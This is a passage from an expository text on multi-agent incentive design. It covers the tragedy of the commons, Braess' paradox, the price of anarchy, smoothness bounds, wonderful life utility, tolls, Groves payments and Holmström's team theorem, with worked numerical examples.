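Karpoff (2021) criticises Hardin's account on property-rights grounds. Hardin blamed overuse on free choice in a world of limited capacity, which made coercion seem the natural remedy. Karpoff credits Gordon and other economists before Hardin with a better diagnosis, that people overuse a resource because rights to use it are not exclusive. If so, a fence and a village rule against outsiders both address the cause.

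Hardin eventually accepted part of the criticism. He titled a 1991 essay *The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons*, and wrote in *Science* in 1998 that, to judge by his critics, his biggest mistake had been leaving out the word "unmanaged". The 1991 essay, which Totten (2008) reproduces on a blog, criticises Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people who intend only their own gain still advance the interests of society. Hardin treats this idea as an article of faith. His concession about management does not affect this criticism, because users of a managed common no longer rely on the invisible hand.

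The concession turns a forecast into a conditional claim. Selfish users will take too much if nothing restrains them and c is between 1 and n for an extra unit of use. Calling a given pasture or fishery a common does not show that it meets these conditions, so each case has to be checked.

The model also shows that a quota has to be enforced even when almost everyone keeps to it. Suppose that nine of ten users keep to their quota of 1/20. The tenth does best by taking 0.275, which raises her utility from 0.025 to about 0.076 and cuts each of the others' from 0.025 to about 0.014. Suppose also that a warden could prevent this at a cost of 0.02. No single neighbour would pay for the warden alone, since each would lose only about 0.011 to the overuse, although the nine together would lose about 0.10. If all ten users split the cost, each pays 0.002.

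## Traffic and networks: how much selfish choice can cost

A road is a shared resource, and drivers crowd it for the same reason herders overstock a pasture. But most drivers have to make the journey and choose only their route, so the loss takes a different form and often has a limit. Researchers who study traffic and computer networks usually count costs instead of utilities. Let C be the total cost to all travellers, so that the world utility G is −C. The system is weakly trivial because if no traveller's cost is higher in one outcome than in another, the total isn't higher either.

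### The cost that a router ignores

In the two-router network of Wolpert and Tumer, router X chooses between A and B, and Y's packet may already be at B. Let V_B(z) be the cost per packet at B when z packets are there, and let y_B be 1 if Y has chosen B and 0 otherwise. If X also chooses B, the packets there cost (1 + y_B) × V_B(1 + y_B) in total. X counts only its own V_B(1 + y_B) and ignores the other term, y_B × V_B(1 + y_B). To minimise the total cost, X would also have to count the rise in cost for Y's packet. The full increase in cost at B is

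V_B(1 + y_B) + y_B × [V_B(1 + y_B) − V_B(y_B)].

X should choose A whenever a packet there costs less than the total increase in cost from sending it to B. In the earlier example, a packet costs 5 at A. Sending it to B costs 4 and raises the other packet's cost there from 1 to 4, so the total increase is 4 + (4 − 1) = 7 and X should pick A. X picks B because it counts only the new packet's cost of 4.

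Sending smaller packets does not remove the problem. For a very small packet, the extra cost at B per unit of traffic is V_B(y_B) + y_B × V_B′(y_B), where V_B′ is the rate at which the cost per packet rises with traffic. Halving the packet's size halves both the harm to Y's traffic and the saving to X, so the comparison between them has the same result.

In the earlier example, two routers crowd onto a shared link for a different reason, which Tumer and Wolpert identify as "mistaken cost estimates". Better forecasts would solve that problem but would not change X's choice at B, because X already knows where Y's packet is.

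### A new road that slows everyone down

In Braess' paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968, adding a road makes every journey slower. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate it with six travellers going from one town to another. On the north route, the first link delays each traveller by 10x when x travellers are on it, and the second by 50 + x. The south route has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's delay is 30 + 53 = 83, and the total is 498.

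Suppose a new link, costing 10 + x, joins the midpoints of the two routes. A traveller can take the first 10x link, cross over, and finish on the other 10x link. For someone travelling alone, this shortcut costs 10 + 11 + 10 = 31, compared with 61 for either old route. The table shows what happens with six travellers.

| Travellers north / south / shortcut | Cost on north route | Cost on south route | Cost on shortcut | Total |
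|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 / 0 | 83 | 83 | – | 498 |
| 2 / 3 / 1 | 82 | 93 | 81 | 524 |
| 2 / 2 / 2 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |
| 0 / 0 / 6 | – | – | 136 | 816 |

The first traveller to leave the north route for the shortcut saves 2, since her cost falls from 83 to 81. The two who stay on the north route save 1 each, but the three on the south route each lose 10 because she now shares their last link, so the total rises by 26. One of the south travellers then saves 1 by switching to the shortcut, and the total rises by another 28.

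With two travellers on each route, nobody can gain by switching. Moving from the shortcut to an old route would raise a traveller's travel cost from 92 to 40 + 53 = 93. Moving from an old route to the shortcut would raise it to 40 + 13 + 50 = 103, and moving to the other old route would also raise it to 103. Under any other division of the six travellers, someone could gain by switching, so greedy travellers end up with a travel cost of 92 each. The best total is still 498, which they could reach by ignoring the new link.

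Closing the link would make everyone better off, and weak triviality correctly implies that it would also lower the total cost. But no traveller can close the link, and any one of them could save 2 by using it if all the others ignored it.

The total cost of 552 is 11 per cent above the best possible total and far below the worst, which is 816 when all six travellers take the shortcut. From that worst outcome, a greedy traveller who switches to the north route cuts her own cost from 136 to 111 and the total from 816 to 736, so the system is not anti-factored. Greedy travellers reach the same equilibrium whether they start from the best outcome or the worst.

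Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, give a version of Braess's paradox with a continuous stream of traffic, in which adding a link that takes no time to cross raises everyone's travel time from 3/2 to 2. They also describe a mechanical counterpart that Cohen and Horowitz built from strings and springs. A weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with two slack strings as alternative supports. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise, because each spring then carries half the load.

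### The price of anarchy

In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed measuring the damage from selfish choice by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome, now called the price of anarchy. When lower totals are better, as with travel time, this is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, so a ratio of 1 means that selfish choice does no damage. In the six-traveller network, the ratio is 552/498, or about 1.11.

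In the journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) study agents who send traffic over parallel links, where each agent's delay equals the traffic on its link. They define the system's cost as the expected traffic on the busiest link, rather than a sum over agents. Suppose two agents with one unit of traffic each toss a coin to choose between two identical links. Neither can do better by changing its odds. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2, and otherwise each link carries 1, so the expected cost is 3/2. The best possible cost is 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that 3/2 is the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to best cost on two identical links, for any number of agents.

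This measure is weakly trivial when the agents make definite choices, because the traffic on the busiest link is the delay of the worst-off agent. It may not be weakly trivial when choices are random and delays are expected values. Suppose four agents each pick one of four links at random. Each expects a delay of 1.75, and the busiest link carries 2.125 on average. If they instead split into pairs on two of the links, every agent's delay would rise to 2, even though the traffic on the busiest link would fall to 2. This cannot happen with a summed cost, because the expected total is always the sum of the expected individual costs.

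### Pigou's two roads

The simplest network with a price of anarchy above 1, when travel times are summed over all drivers, comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. One unit of traffic, made up of very many drivers, travels between two towns by two roads. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it.

The short road never takes longer than the long one, so at equilibrium everybody uses it and the total is 1. If only a fraction x used it, the total would be

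C = x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1.

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. At the best outcome, half of the drivers take half an hour and the rest take an hour. Every driver takes an hour at the equilibrium, so half of them are better off at the best outcome and nobody is worse off.

Greedy play in Pigou's network gives a total travel time of 1, and no other division of the traffic gives a higher total. Greedy play thus minimises the world utility, but its total is only a third above the best. In a network where the minimum total travel time is high, even the worst outcome may not be much worse than the best.

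The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose we measure the time drivers save compared with taking the long road. If a fraction x of drivers take the other road, each of them saves 1 − x, so the total saving is x(1 − x), the same formula as for the shared pasture. At equilibrium drivers save nothing, while the best outcome saves 1/4, so selfish choice loses the entire possible saving. Measuring savings instead of travel times changes neither the drivers' behaviour nor the ranking of outcomes. The ratio of 4/3 seems mild only because it compares the loss with total travel time, most of which was unavoidable.

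Roughgarden and Tardos prove that the ratio of selfish to optimal total delay is at most 4/3 in any network where the delay on each link is a linear function ax + b of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total. Their version of Braess' paradox, where the delay rises from 3/2 to 2, reaches this limit. The theorem also implies that when a network of strings and springs holds up a weight, cutting some of them can never reduce the distance from the support to the weight by more than a quarter.

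### Steeper costs

Real roads and routers can carry a lot of traffic with little delay and then slow down sharply. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, changes the delay on Pigou's short road from x to x^p. Everybody still takes that road and the total delay is still 1, but the lowest possible total falls as p grows.

| p | Best share on the short road | Best total | Price of anarchy |
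|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.615 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.528 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.285 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.055 | 18 |

At p = 100, if about one driver in twenty took the long road, everyone else's delay would fall from an hour to 36 seconds. But the drivers who took the long road would get none of that saving.

The price of anarchy grows without limit as p rises, roughly in proportion to p divided by its logarithm. Roughgarden proves that these two-road examples are the worst case for polynomial delays of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients. Any network with such delays, whatever its layout, has a price of anarchy no higher than the figure in the table. Braess' paradox may also occur in a complicated network, but it cannot push the ratio above this bound.

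For packet networks, a common formula puts the delay on a link at 1/(u − x), where u is the link's capacity and x its traffic. Roughgarden finds that the worst ratio is then

½ × (1 + √(u_min/(u_min − R_max))),

where u_min is the smallest capacity of any link and R_max is the most traffic that may enter the network. If every link can carry at least 100 packets a second and total traffic stays below 75, selfish routing costs at most 1.5 times the optimum. If traffic may reach 99, the ratio can be as high as 5.5. Spare capacity therefore limits the damage from selfish routing even if the routers' incentives stay the same.

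Roughgarden and Tardos also show that, however steeply delays rise with traffic, the total travel time under selfish routing is never more than the total for twice as much traffic under the best possible routing. In Pigou's network with p = 100, the selfish total is 1. The best total is 0.055 for the same traffic and 1.055 for twice as much, because the extra drivers have to use the long road.

### Roughgarden's smoothness argument

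Defining world utility as the sum of private utilities does not by itself limit the price of anarchy. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 0.001, the best total is 3,000 times the equilibrium total. Limiting the price of anarchy requires a further condition on how strongly the agents affect one another.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified a condition of this kind behind many separate proofs. Take any two outcomes, s and s\*. Starting from s, imagine that player i alone switches to its action in s\*, and note what it would pay. Do this for each player in turn and add up the answers. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if this sum is never more than λ times the total cost of s\* plus μ times the total cost of s:

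Σ C_i(s\*_i, s_{−i}) ≤ λ × C(s\*) + μ × C(s).

If λ and μ are small, players who each follow a good plan cannot do very badly, even when the others don't follow it.

Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and s\* the best outcome, and suppose μ is less than 1. The proof has three steps:

1. C(s) = Σ C_i(s), because the total is the sum of the players' costs.
2. Σ C_i(s) ≤ Σ C_i(s\*_i, s_{−i}), because no player at an equilibrium can gain by switching alone.
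3. Σ C_i(s\*_i, s_{−i}) ≤ λ × C(s\*) + μ × C(s), because the game is smooth.

Together these give C(s) ≤ λ × C(s\*) + μ × C(s), and hence

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s\*).

The summed objective is useful here. Step 2 concerns each player separately, and its result applies to the whole system only because step 1 equates the total with the sum of the players' costs. The mistaken argument for aligning agents by summing their utilities also went from individual gains to the total, but it assumed that each agent ends up better off than before. Step 2 assumes only that no agent would do better by switching alone.

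The 4/3 limit for linear delays follows in a few lines. Let f be the traffic on a link at equilibrium and f\* its traffic under the best routing. At equilibrium all traffic is on the cheapest routes, so rerouting it according to the best plan, at the current delays, would not lower its cost. On a link with delay af + b, the rerouted traffic would cost (af + b) × f\*. Since (f\* − f/2)² is never negative, f × f\* is at most f\*² + f²/4, and therefore

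(af + b) × f\* ≤ (af\* + b) × f\* + ¼ × af².

Adding this up over all links gives C(s) ≤ C(s\*) + ¼ × C(s), so λ is 1, μ is 1/4 and the ratio is at most 4/3.

If each traveller is a whole unit, as in Wolpert and Tumer's example, one person who switches routes adds noticeably to the traffic on the new one. Suppose z travellers now use a link and y would use it under the best plan. Each of those y travellers would find at most z + 1 travellers there, including herself. The proof uses the inequality y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², which holds for all non-negative integers. This gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the ratio is at most 5/2, and some networks reach that bound.

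Such limits apply to a whole class of networks and may be useless for a particular one. In the six-traveller network, the limit of 5/2 allows a total of up to 1,245, but the worst possible total is only 816. In Pigou's network, the limit of 4/3 is exact, but every possible outcome falls within it.

### Learners that never settle

The smoothness inequality must hold for every outcome s, not just for equilibria, so it also gives a bound for players who are still learning. Suppose they repeat the game many times. A player's regret is its average cost minus the lowest average cost it could have had by always using the same action, given what the others did. Standard learning programs drive their regret towards zero using only their own past choices and results. Roughgarden proves that if every player does so, the average total cost is eventually at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, even if the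 players keep cycling and never reach an equilibrium. In the proof, low regret replaces step 2, because it ensures that each player's average cost is at most slightly higher than if it had always played s\*_i.

The two routers with a shared link do not meet this condition if they keep responding to each other's last choice. Each router's penalty alternates between 4 and 2, averaging 3, while always using its second link would give a penalty of 2. Each router's regret therefore stays at 1 however long the game lasts.

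A somewhat higher limit still applies when travellers don't choose their best route. If they accept any route that takes up to 10 per cent longer than their best one, the limit for linear delays and indivisible travellers rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

Some games have a good price of anarchy that no smoothness argument can prove. In network formation games, each player pays for links to others and wants to be close to everyone. A player who follows the best plan while the others do not may be left in a disconnected network, at infinite cost, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Even in simple games, random choices can lead to higher costs than definite ones. Roughgarden describes four players who each pick one of six identical resources, where a player's cost is the number of players using the same resource. Each player's cost is 1 if they all pick different resources, but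 the expected cost is 1.5 if they all pick at random, and no player can then do better by changing its own odds.

*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) extends the method to designers who choose the private costs. Step 1 of the original method fails if the total is greater than the sum of those costs. The paper removes this restriction with a more general condition, which also gives tighter limits. It proves that the original method always gives its best limit when the private costs add up exactly to the total, but that other private costs may give a lower true price of anarchy. A designer who relied on the original method would therefore favour exact sums even where another choice was better.

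### Valid utility games

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, studied games in which players add something of value, such as firms that open shops or other facilities. In a "valid utility game", the world utility depends on the collection of everything the players provide, and three conditions hold:

- The more there is already, the less a further item adds. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.
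- Each player receives at least its marginal contribution, the amount by which the world utility would fall if it withdrew.
- The players' utilities add up to no more than the world utility.

If, in addition, providing more never lowers the world utility, every Nash equilibrium reaches at least half of the highest possible value.

To see why, suppose each player at an equilibrium s considers switching, on its own, to its part in the best outcome s\*. It would receive at least what that part adds to the others' current provision. By the first condition, this is at least what the part would add to a larger collection containing all of s and the parts of s\* contributed by earlier players. Summed over the players, the utilities from switching are therefore at least G(s and s\* together) − G(s). Since adding provision never lowers G, this is at least G(s\*) − G(s). At an equilibrium no player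 gains by switching, so the players' current utilities sum to at least this much. They also sum to at most G(s). Hence G(s) ≥ G(s\*) − G(s), so G(s) is at least half of G(s\*).

The loss can arise with just two bakers, one who can open in either of two villages and another who can open only in village 1. The customers in village 1 are worth 100 a day, and those in village 2 are worth 99. If both bakers open in village 1, all the customers there prefer the first baker. She therefore chooses village 1, where she earns 100 instead of 99. The total is 100, but it would have been 199 if she had gone to village 2. The other baker would have served the same customers in village 1, so the first baker's marginal contribution there is zero, even though she is paid 100.

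Under the second condition, a player always receives at least what it adds, so it will not neglect something valuable because the benefit goes to others, as happens in the public goods game. Players may still be rewarded too much for taking customers from each other, which can reduce the total by up to half.

The shared pasture meets all three of Vetta's numbered conditions as long as total use X stays below 1. Each further unit of use adds less than the last, the users' utilities add up exactly to G = X(1 − X), and each user receives more than she contributes to G because her own utility leaves out the harm to the others. But more use lowers G once X passes 1/2, so the extra condition fails. With six or more users, total utility at equilibrium is less than half of its maximum.

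The proof breaks down where it combines s and s\*. With ten users, equilibrium use is 0.91 and the best use is 0.5. They add up to 1.41, where G is about −0.58. A guarantee that G at equilibrium is at least half of a negative number is useless. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki point out in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) that Vetta's theorem still holds without the extra condition if it includes an additive correction that depends on the function. In a commons, this correction can exceed the resource's maximum yield.

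### Recent work on learning agents

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to programs that learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends that people training independent agents compute the price of anarchy before blaming the learning program. According to the paper, if the gap between the agents' outcome and the best possible one equals the price of anarchy, it is "the system working as specified", and a larger gap is a failure of learning.

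This test works well for Wolpert and Tumer's two examples. In the six-traveller network, the travellers' loss of 11 per cent equals the price of anarchy, and more skilful travellers would lose just as much. With the shared link, the price of anarchy is 1, but the routers' mistakes raise the total cost to 8/3 of the optimum, so better learning would help. However, the price of anarchy has to cover random equilibria as well, because the four players who choose at random incur a cost 50 per cent above the optimum without anyone making a mistake. A small gap between the observed loss and the price of anarchy doesn't show that learning has succeeded, because the price refers to the worst equilibrium and a better one may exist.

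*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) proposes a "Price of Learning", which measures the inefficiency at each moment while agents are changing their behaviour. Unlike the price of anarchy, it can reveal losses that occur on the way to an equilibrium.

The limit of 5/2 may be too pessimistic for agents that learn gradually. Piliouras and colleagues showed that such learners move away from the bad equilibrium in the three-player game that reaches this limit. The actions supporting that equilibrium are worse than some alternative in almost every situation. This result covers only one game, so other networks may still have poor equilibria that attract learners.

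*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) applies smoothness to a game in which decision-makers may all rely on the same ranking technology. If the rankings meet a condition called stochastic consistency, the game is (1,1)-smooth, like Vetta's games. Selfish choice then achieves at least half of the best possible total, and this also holds for learners with vanishing regret.

All of these limits for summed welfare require comparable utilities. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. Multiplying Column's payoffs by ten changes nobody's behaviour but raises it to 50/11, or about 4.5. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) avoids this by using Nash welfare, which multiplies the agents' utilities instead of adding them. In the same game, the product is 9 at mutual cooperation and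 1 at mutual defection. The rescaling makes these 90 and 10, so the ratio stays 9. The paper's "multiplicative smoothness" gives limits on this ratio that also cover learners with vanishing regret. The product never falls when a positive utility rises, so a system judged by it is still weakly trivial.

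## Changing the private utilities: team games, wonderful life utility and tolls

A bound on the price of anarchy limits how much selfish agents can lose, but it doesn't improve their choices. To do that, a designer has to change what the agents pursue. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert describe two ways to do this. The designer can assign new private utilities to agents such as satellites or routers, or add incentives to the private utilities that people already have.

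### Team games and learnability

The simplest assignment is the team game, which is factored because every agent's private utility is G itself.

Agents have difficulty finding out which actions raise G. In the linear example with ten agents and k = 3, each unit of activity adds 1 to the agent's own utility and subtracts 3 from the others' combined utility, so G is −2 times the total activity. An agent that switches from 1 to 0 raises G by 2. But if the other nine pick 0 or 1 at random, G varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 3. The agent would have to try each action about 18 times before the difference of 2 amounted to two standard errors. With 1,001 agents, the standard deviation is about 32 and each action would need about 2,000 trials. The other agents are also learning during these trials, so the early results go out of date.

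Wolpert and Tumer call the relevant property learnability. Start from a given outcome and find the average size of the change in an agent's utility when that agent alone switches to other actions. Then divide it by the average size of the change when all the other agents switch and this one doesn't. The numerator is the signal that the agent tries to detect, and the denominator is the noise that hides it. For small changes in numerical actions this becomes

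learnability = ‖∂g_i/∂a_i‖ ÷ ‖∂g_i/∂a_{−i}‖,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. A single value means little, because it depends on the units in which we measure the actions. Comparing two utilities at the same outcome shows which of them the agent will probably find easier to learn.

In the linear example with k = 3, an agent in a team game of ten has a learnability of 1/3. Its original selfish utility has a learnability of 1, so the agent learns to do the wrong thing more easily. A utility that depends only on the agent's own action has no noise, but it is factored only if G ranks that agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do. Wolpert and Tumer conclude that a designer usually has to trade factoredness off against learnability. They would give factoredness more weight as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that the system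 doesn't settle at the wrong one.

Team games also need a lot of communication. In a network, someone would have to tell every router the throughput of the whole network at each step. In their paper on payoff functions, Wolpert and Tumer see the same weakness in stock options. They think options work better in small companies, because an employee of a large one can hardly see how her work affects the share price.

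### Wonderful life utility

Wolpert and Tumer's alternative keeps the incentive of the team game and removes much of the noise. Choose a default action d_i for each agent, such as doing nothing. The agent's wonderful life utility is

WLU_i = G(a_i, a_{−i}) − G(d_i, a_{−i}).

The second term is what G would be if agent i took its default action and all other agents kept their current actions. Wonderful life utility is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Later work calls this utility and closely related functions "difference rewards".

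To prove that the system is factored, suppose agent i switches from b_i to a_i while the others keep their actions. The second term doesn't contain agent i's action, so it stays the same and cancels:

WLU_i(a_i, a_{−i}) − WLU_i(b_i, a_{−i}) = G(a_i, a_{−i}) − G(b_i, a_{−i}).

For any default that doesn't depend on what the agent does, the private utility changes by exactly as much as G.

In the linear example with a default of 0, the terms that depend on the other agents' actions cancel, so agent i's wonderful life utility is (1 − k)a_i. When k is 3, this is −2a_i, so every agent abstains and G rises from −20 to 0, its maximum. When k is 0.5, each agent still chooses 1, which is also best for G.

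| Agent's private utility (n = 10, k = 3) | Factored? | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| its own gain minus the harm it suffers | no | 1 |
| G (team game) | yes | 1/3 |
| wonderful life utility | yes | infinite |

The cancellation is seldom so complete. On the shared pasture, G = X(1 − X), where X is total use. Let Y be what everyone except user i takes. With a default of 0, her wonderful life utility is

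x_i(1 − X) − x_i·Y.

The first part is her original utility. The second is the harm she does to the others, since her use lowers the value of each of their Y units by x_i. Her utility now changes at a rate of 1 − 2X as she takes more, so she takes more when total use is below 1/2 and less when it is above. Total use settles at 1/2 and G at its maximum of 0.25, for any number of users. Under the original utilities, ten selfish users took a total of 0.909, which reduced G to 0.083.

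If the ten users share the pasture equally, each takes 0.05 and has a new utility of 0.0025. These utilities sum to only 0.025, a tenth of G, yet users who selfishly maximize them reach the best total. Under the old utilities, which summed exactly to G, they reached a third of that total.

The new system isn't even weakly trivial. If everyone cut their use from 0.05 to 0.03, each user's new utility would rise from 0.0025 to 0.0129, but G would fall from 0.25 to 0.21. No user would make that cut alone, because her own utility would drop to 0.0021.

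Wonderful life utility doesn't determine how the users divide the pasture, since one user taking 0.5 while the rest take nothing is also an equilibrium. It also doesn't prevent overshooting when everyone reacts at once. On an empty pasture, each of the ten would do best to take 0.5, and if they all did, G would be −20.

### Choosing the default

Any default makes the system factored, but some leave less noise. If the default on the pasture is d, user i's utility changes at a rate of −2(x_i − d) as the others take more. At x_i = 0.05, this rate is −0.1 with a default of 0 and zero with a default of 0.05. The effect of her own action on her utility is the same in both cases. A default close to the agent's usual action therefore removes most of the noise.

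Wolpert and Tumer took this further with the aristocrat utility, which subtracts from G its average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. Under some approximations, it has the least noise of all utilities of the form "G minus something the agent cannot influence". But receiving this utility changes how the agent behaves, which changes the probabilities used in the average, so the utility no longer matches the agent's behaviour. A wonderful life utility with a fixed default near the average action avoids this circularity. The default need not be an action that any agent could take. For example, in the bar problem it can be one seventh of a visit on each night.

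In systems that run over time, an agent's action also affects what others do later. Wolpert and Tumer call everything it affects the agent's effect set. To compute the second term, they take the actual history, replace the entries in the effect set with defaults, and evaluate G on the result, even if such a history could never occur. Because they don't try to work out how history would have gone without the agent, the designer needs to know G and the effect set but needs no model of the system's dynamics. If the designer includes too much in the effect set, the system stays factored but the agents learn more slowly, while leaving out something important may stop the system from being factored.

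### Tolls and refunds

A toll can have the same effect while the agents keep their own utilities. An agent that pays for the harm it does to others is left with its own gain minus that harm, which is the change in G. In the example of the two workshops, a charge of 4 per hour of noise reduces an owner's marginal gain from running the machine to 8 − 2a_i per hour, so she stops after four hours instead of six. In their paper on routing, Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of giving agents new goals, since a router's new goal need not include its old one.

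On the pasture with ten users, an extra unit of use harms the others by 0.45 at the best outcome. If a manager charges 0.45 per unit, a user stops when 1 − X − x_i = 0.45. All ten then take 0.05, and total use is 1/2. Together they pay 0.225 in tolls and keep 0.025, so the nine tenths of G that seemed to be missing is the toll revenue. A fixed toll is right only for the situation it was calculated for. If five of the users left, the correct charge would be 0.4. Wonderful life utility contains the exact charge, x_i·Y, which adjusts by itself.

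The manager can return the money without changing the users' incentives. Under the exact charge, any two users i and j together pay 2x_i·x_j for crowding each other. The manager can divide this sum among the other eight users, who have no influence on it. If he does so for every pair, the users' utilities add up to G again, and the system is both factored and weakly trivial. This doesn't work with only two users, because there is no third person to receive the money. It also doesn't work if some of the harm depends on all ten users' actions in combination, because every user would then influence the payment for that harm.

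How the city uses the toll revenue matters a great deal to the people who pay. On Pigou's two roads, a toll worth half an hour on the short road sends half of the drivers to the long one, and the average journey falls from 60 minutes to 45. But drivers on the short road spend half an hour travelling and pay the equivalent of another half hour, while the rest drive for an hour. Every driver is exactly as well off as before the toll until the city spends the revenue on them or returns it.

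### Groves payments

To set the right toll, the manager has to know how much harm each action does, but the owner of the quiet workshop has a reason to claim that noise costs her 13 per hour when it costs her 4. Theodore Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973) addresses this problem. Under a Groves scheme, each agent reports its utility function and a coordinator picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Each agent then receives the sum of the others' reported utilities at that outcome, minus any amount that its own report cannot influence. Apart from the subtracted amount, the agent's total payoff is its true utility plus the others' reported utilities. If the agent reports truthfully, the coordinator maximises this sum, so the agent cannot gain by lying.

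The best-known version, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, subtracts the highest total that the others could have reached without the agent. Suppose three neighbours vote on a street lamp that is worth 30 to Ann, 20 to Ben and −40 to Carl, whose bedroom it would light up. The total is 10, so they put it up. Without Ann there would be no lamp, and the other two would have 0 instead of −20, so she pays 20. Ben pays 10 for the same reason. Carl pays nothing, because his report didn't change the decision. He could block the lamp by claiming that it would cost him 60, but he would then have to pay the 50 that Ann and Ben lost, which is more than the harm of 40 he would avoid.

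Clarke's payment and wonderful life utility both compare the actual outcome with one that lacks the agent's contribution. In Clarke's comparison, the others choose again without the agent, while in Wolpert and Tumer's, their actions stay the same. The agent can't influence the subtracted amount in either case, so it can raise its own utility only by raising G.

After their payments, the neighbours are left with 10, 10 and −40. The missing 30 goes to whoever runs the scheme, and if he returns it in a way that depends on the reports, he may give someone a reason to lie. Economists have proved that no Groves scheme balances its budget for every possible set of preferences. In their survey, Wolpert and Tumer note that a designer of artificial agents doesn't need such schemes to get honest reports, because he writes the agents' preferences and already knows them.

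### Holmström's theorem on shared output

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that it is hard to align the members of a team by dividing their output among them. In his model, each member bears the cost of her own effort, and only the team's total output is visible. A sharing rule sets each member's share at every level of output, and the shares must always add up to the whole output. Holmström proved that no such rule makes the efficient level of effort a Nash equilibrium.

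The proof is short when the functions are smooth. Efficiency requires each worker to continue until the effort of producing one more unit of output lowers her utility by 1. She will do so only if her share rises by 1 with each extra unit of output. That would have to hold for all n workers, so their shares would rise by n in total. Since there is only 1 more unit to divide, this is impossible unless n is 1.

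Suppose ten people each choose an effort e at a private cost of e²/2, and output is the sum of their efforts. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 10, a total cost of 5 and a G of 5. Under equal shares, each worker keeps a tenth of what she adds, so she chooses an effort of 0.1. Output is then 1, total cost is 0.05 and G is 0.95. Any other fixed split of the output gives a lower G. For example, if one person gets all of it, she works efficiently and the others do nothing, so G is 0.5.

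The private utilities in this example add up to G, but each worker is like the employee who gave up her evenings for a small share of the profits.

Holmström solves this by letting an outsider break the budget, so that the payments to the workers need not always add up to the output. Suppose the firm pays each worker the entire output minus 9. Each worker then receives the full value of any extra effort, so everybody chooses an effort of 1 and receives 10 − 9 = 1. These payments add up to the output of 10. If one worker does nothing, output falls to 9, all ten receive nothing, and the outsider keeps the 9. Because the outsider gains when the team fails, the workers may worry that he will make it fail.

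The impossibility also disappears if someone can observe each person's output. Paying each worker for what she adds costs exactly the total output and leads everyone to an effort of 1. This payment is the wonderful life utility for output with a default effort of zero. The pasture manager could likewise return all the tolls because he could see how much each user took.

### The bar experiments

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these ideas in 1999 on their simulated bar with 168 agents and seven nights. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for every night and, after each visit, moved that night's estimate towards the reward it had just received. It picked nights at random but favoured those with high estimates, increasingly so over time. Wolpert and colleagues gave the same learning program three rewards and ran each version 50 times. The weekly totals below come from a typical run after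 2,000 weeks.

| Reward | Do the rewards add up to the weekly total? | Weekly total | Time to reach the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal split of the night's value | yes | 3.25 | never; results got worse |
| the whole weekly total (team game) | no | 6.01 | about 6,500 weeks |
| wonderful life reward | no | 13.05 | less than a thirtieth of that |

The default action here was to stay at home, so an agent's wonderful life reward is the night's value minus its value with one fewer visitor. This reverses the incentive that spoiled the equal split. If 24 agents attend each night, every agent gets −0.058, because all the nights are overcrowded. An agent that moves to another night gets −0.052, because an extra visitor does slightly less damage on a busier night. The agents therefore crowd onto one night, and the other six are no longer overcrowded.

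In the best arrangement, the 132 agents on the crowded night get almost exactly zero. Any of them who moved to one of the six good nights would get about −0.03, so they stay. The other 36 agents get 0.034 each. The rewards sum to about 1.2, while the bar's weekly total is about 13.2. Real drinkers, unlike programmed agents, would not accept an arrangement in which most of them spend every week on a night that is worth nothing.

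When only one night had value, the team game needed 1,250 weeks and the wonderful life reward about a fifth as many. The team game did well with few agents and worse as their number grew, whereas the number of agents hardly affected the wonderful life reward. Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the wonderful life reward is about 11 times as learnable as the team game when the agents are evenly spread. Their formula gives about 23 times for 168 agents, so the advantage may have been larger than they thought. The wonderful life reward also needs less information, because an agent has to know only how many others came on its own night.

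Wolpert and Tumer later compared three defaults in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*: staying at home, attending every night, and an "average" action that spreads the agent's visits evenly over the week. In their experiment, 60 agents chose sets of one to six nights a week, and the results were averaged over 20 runs.

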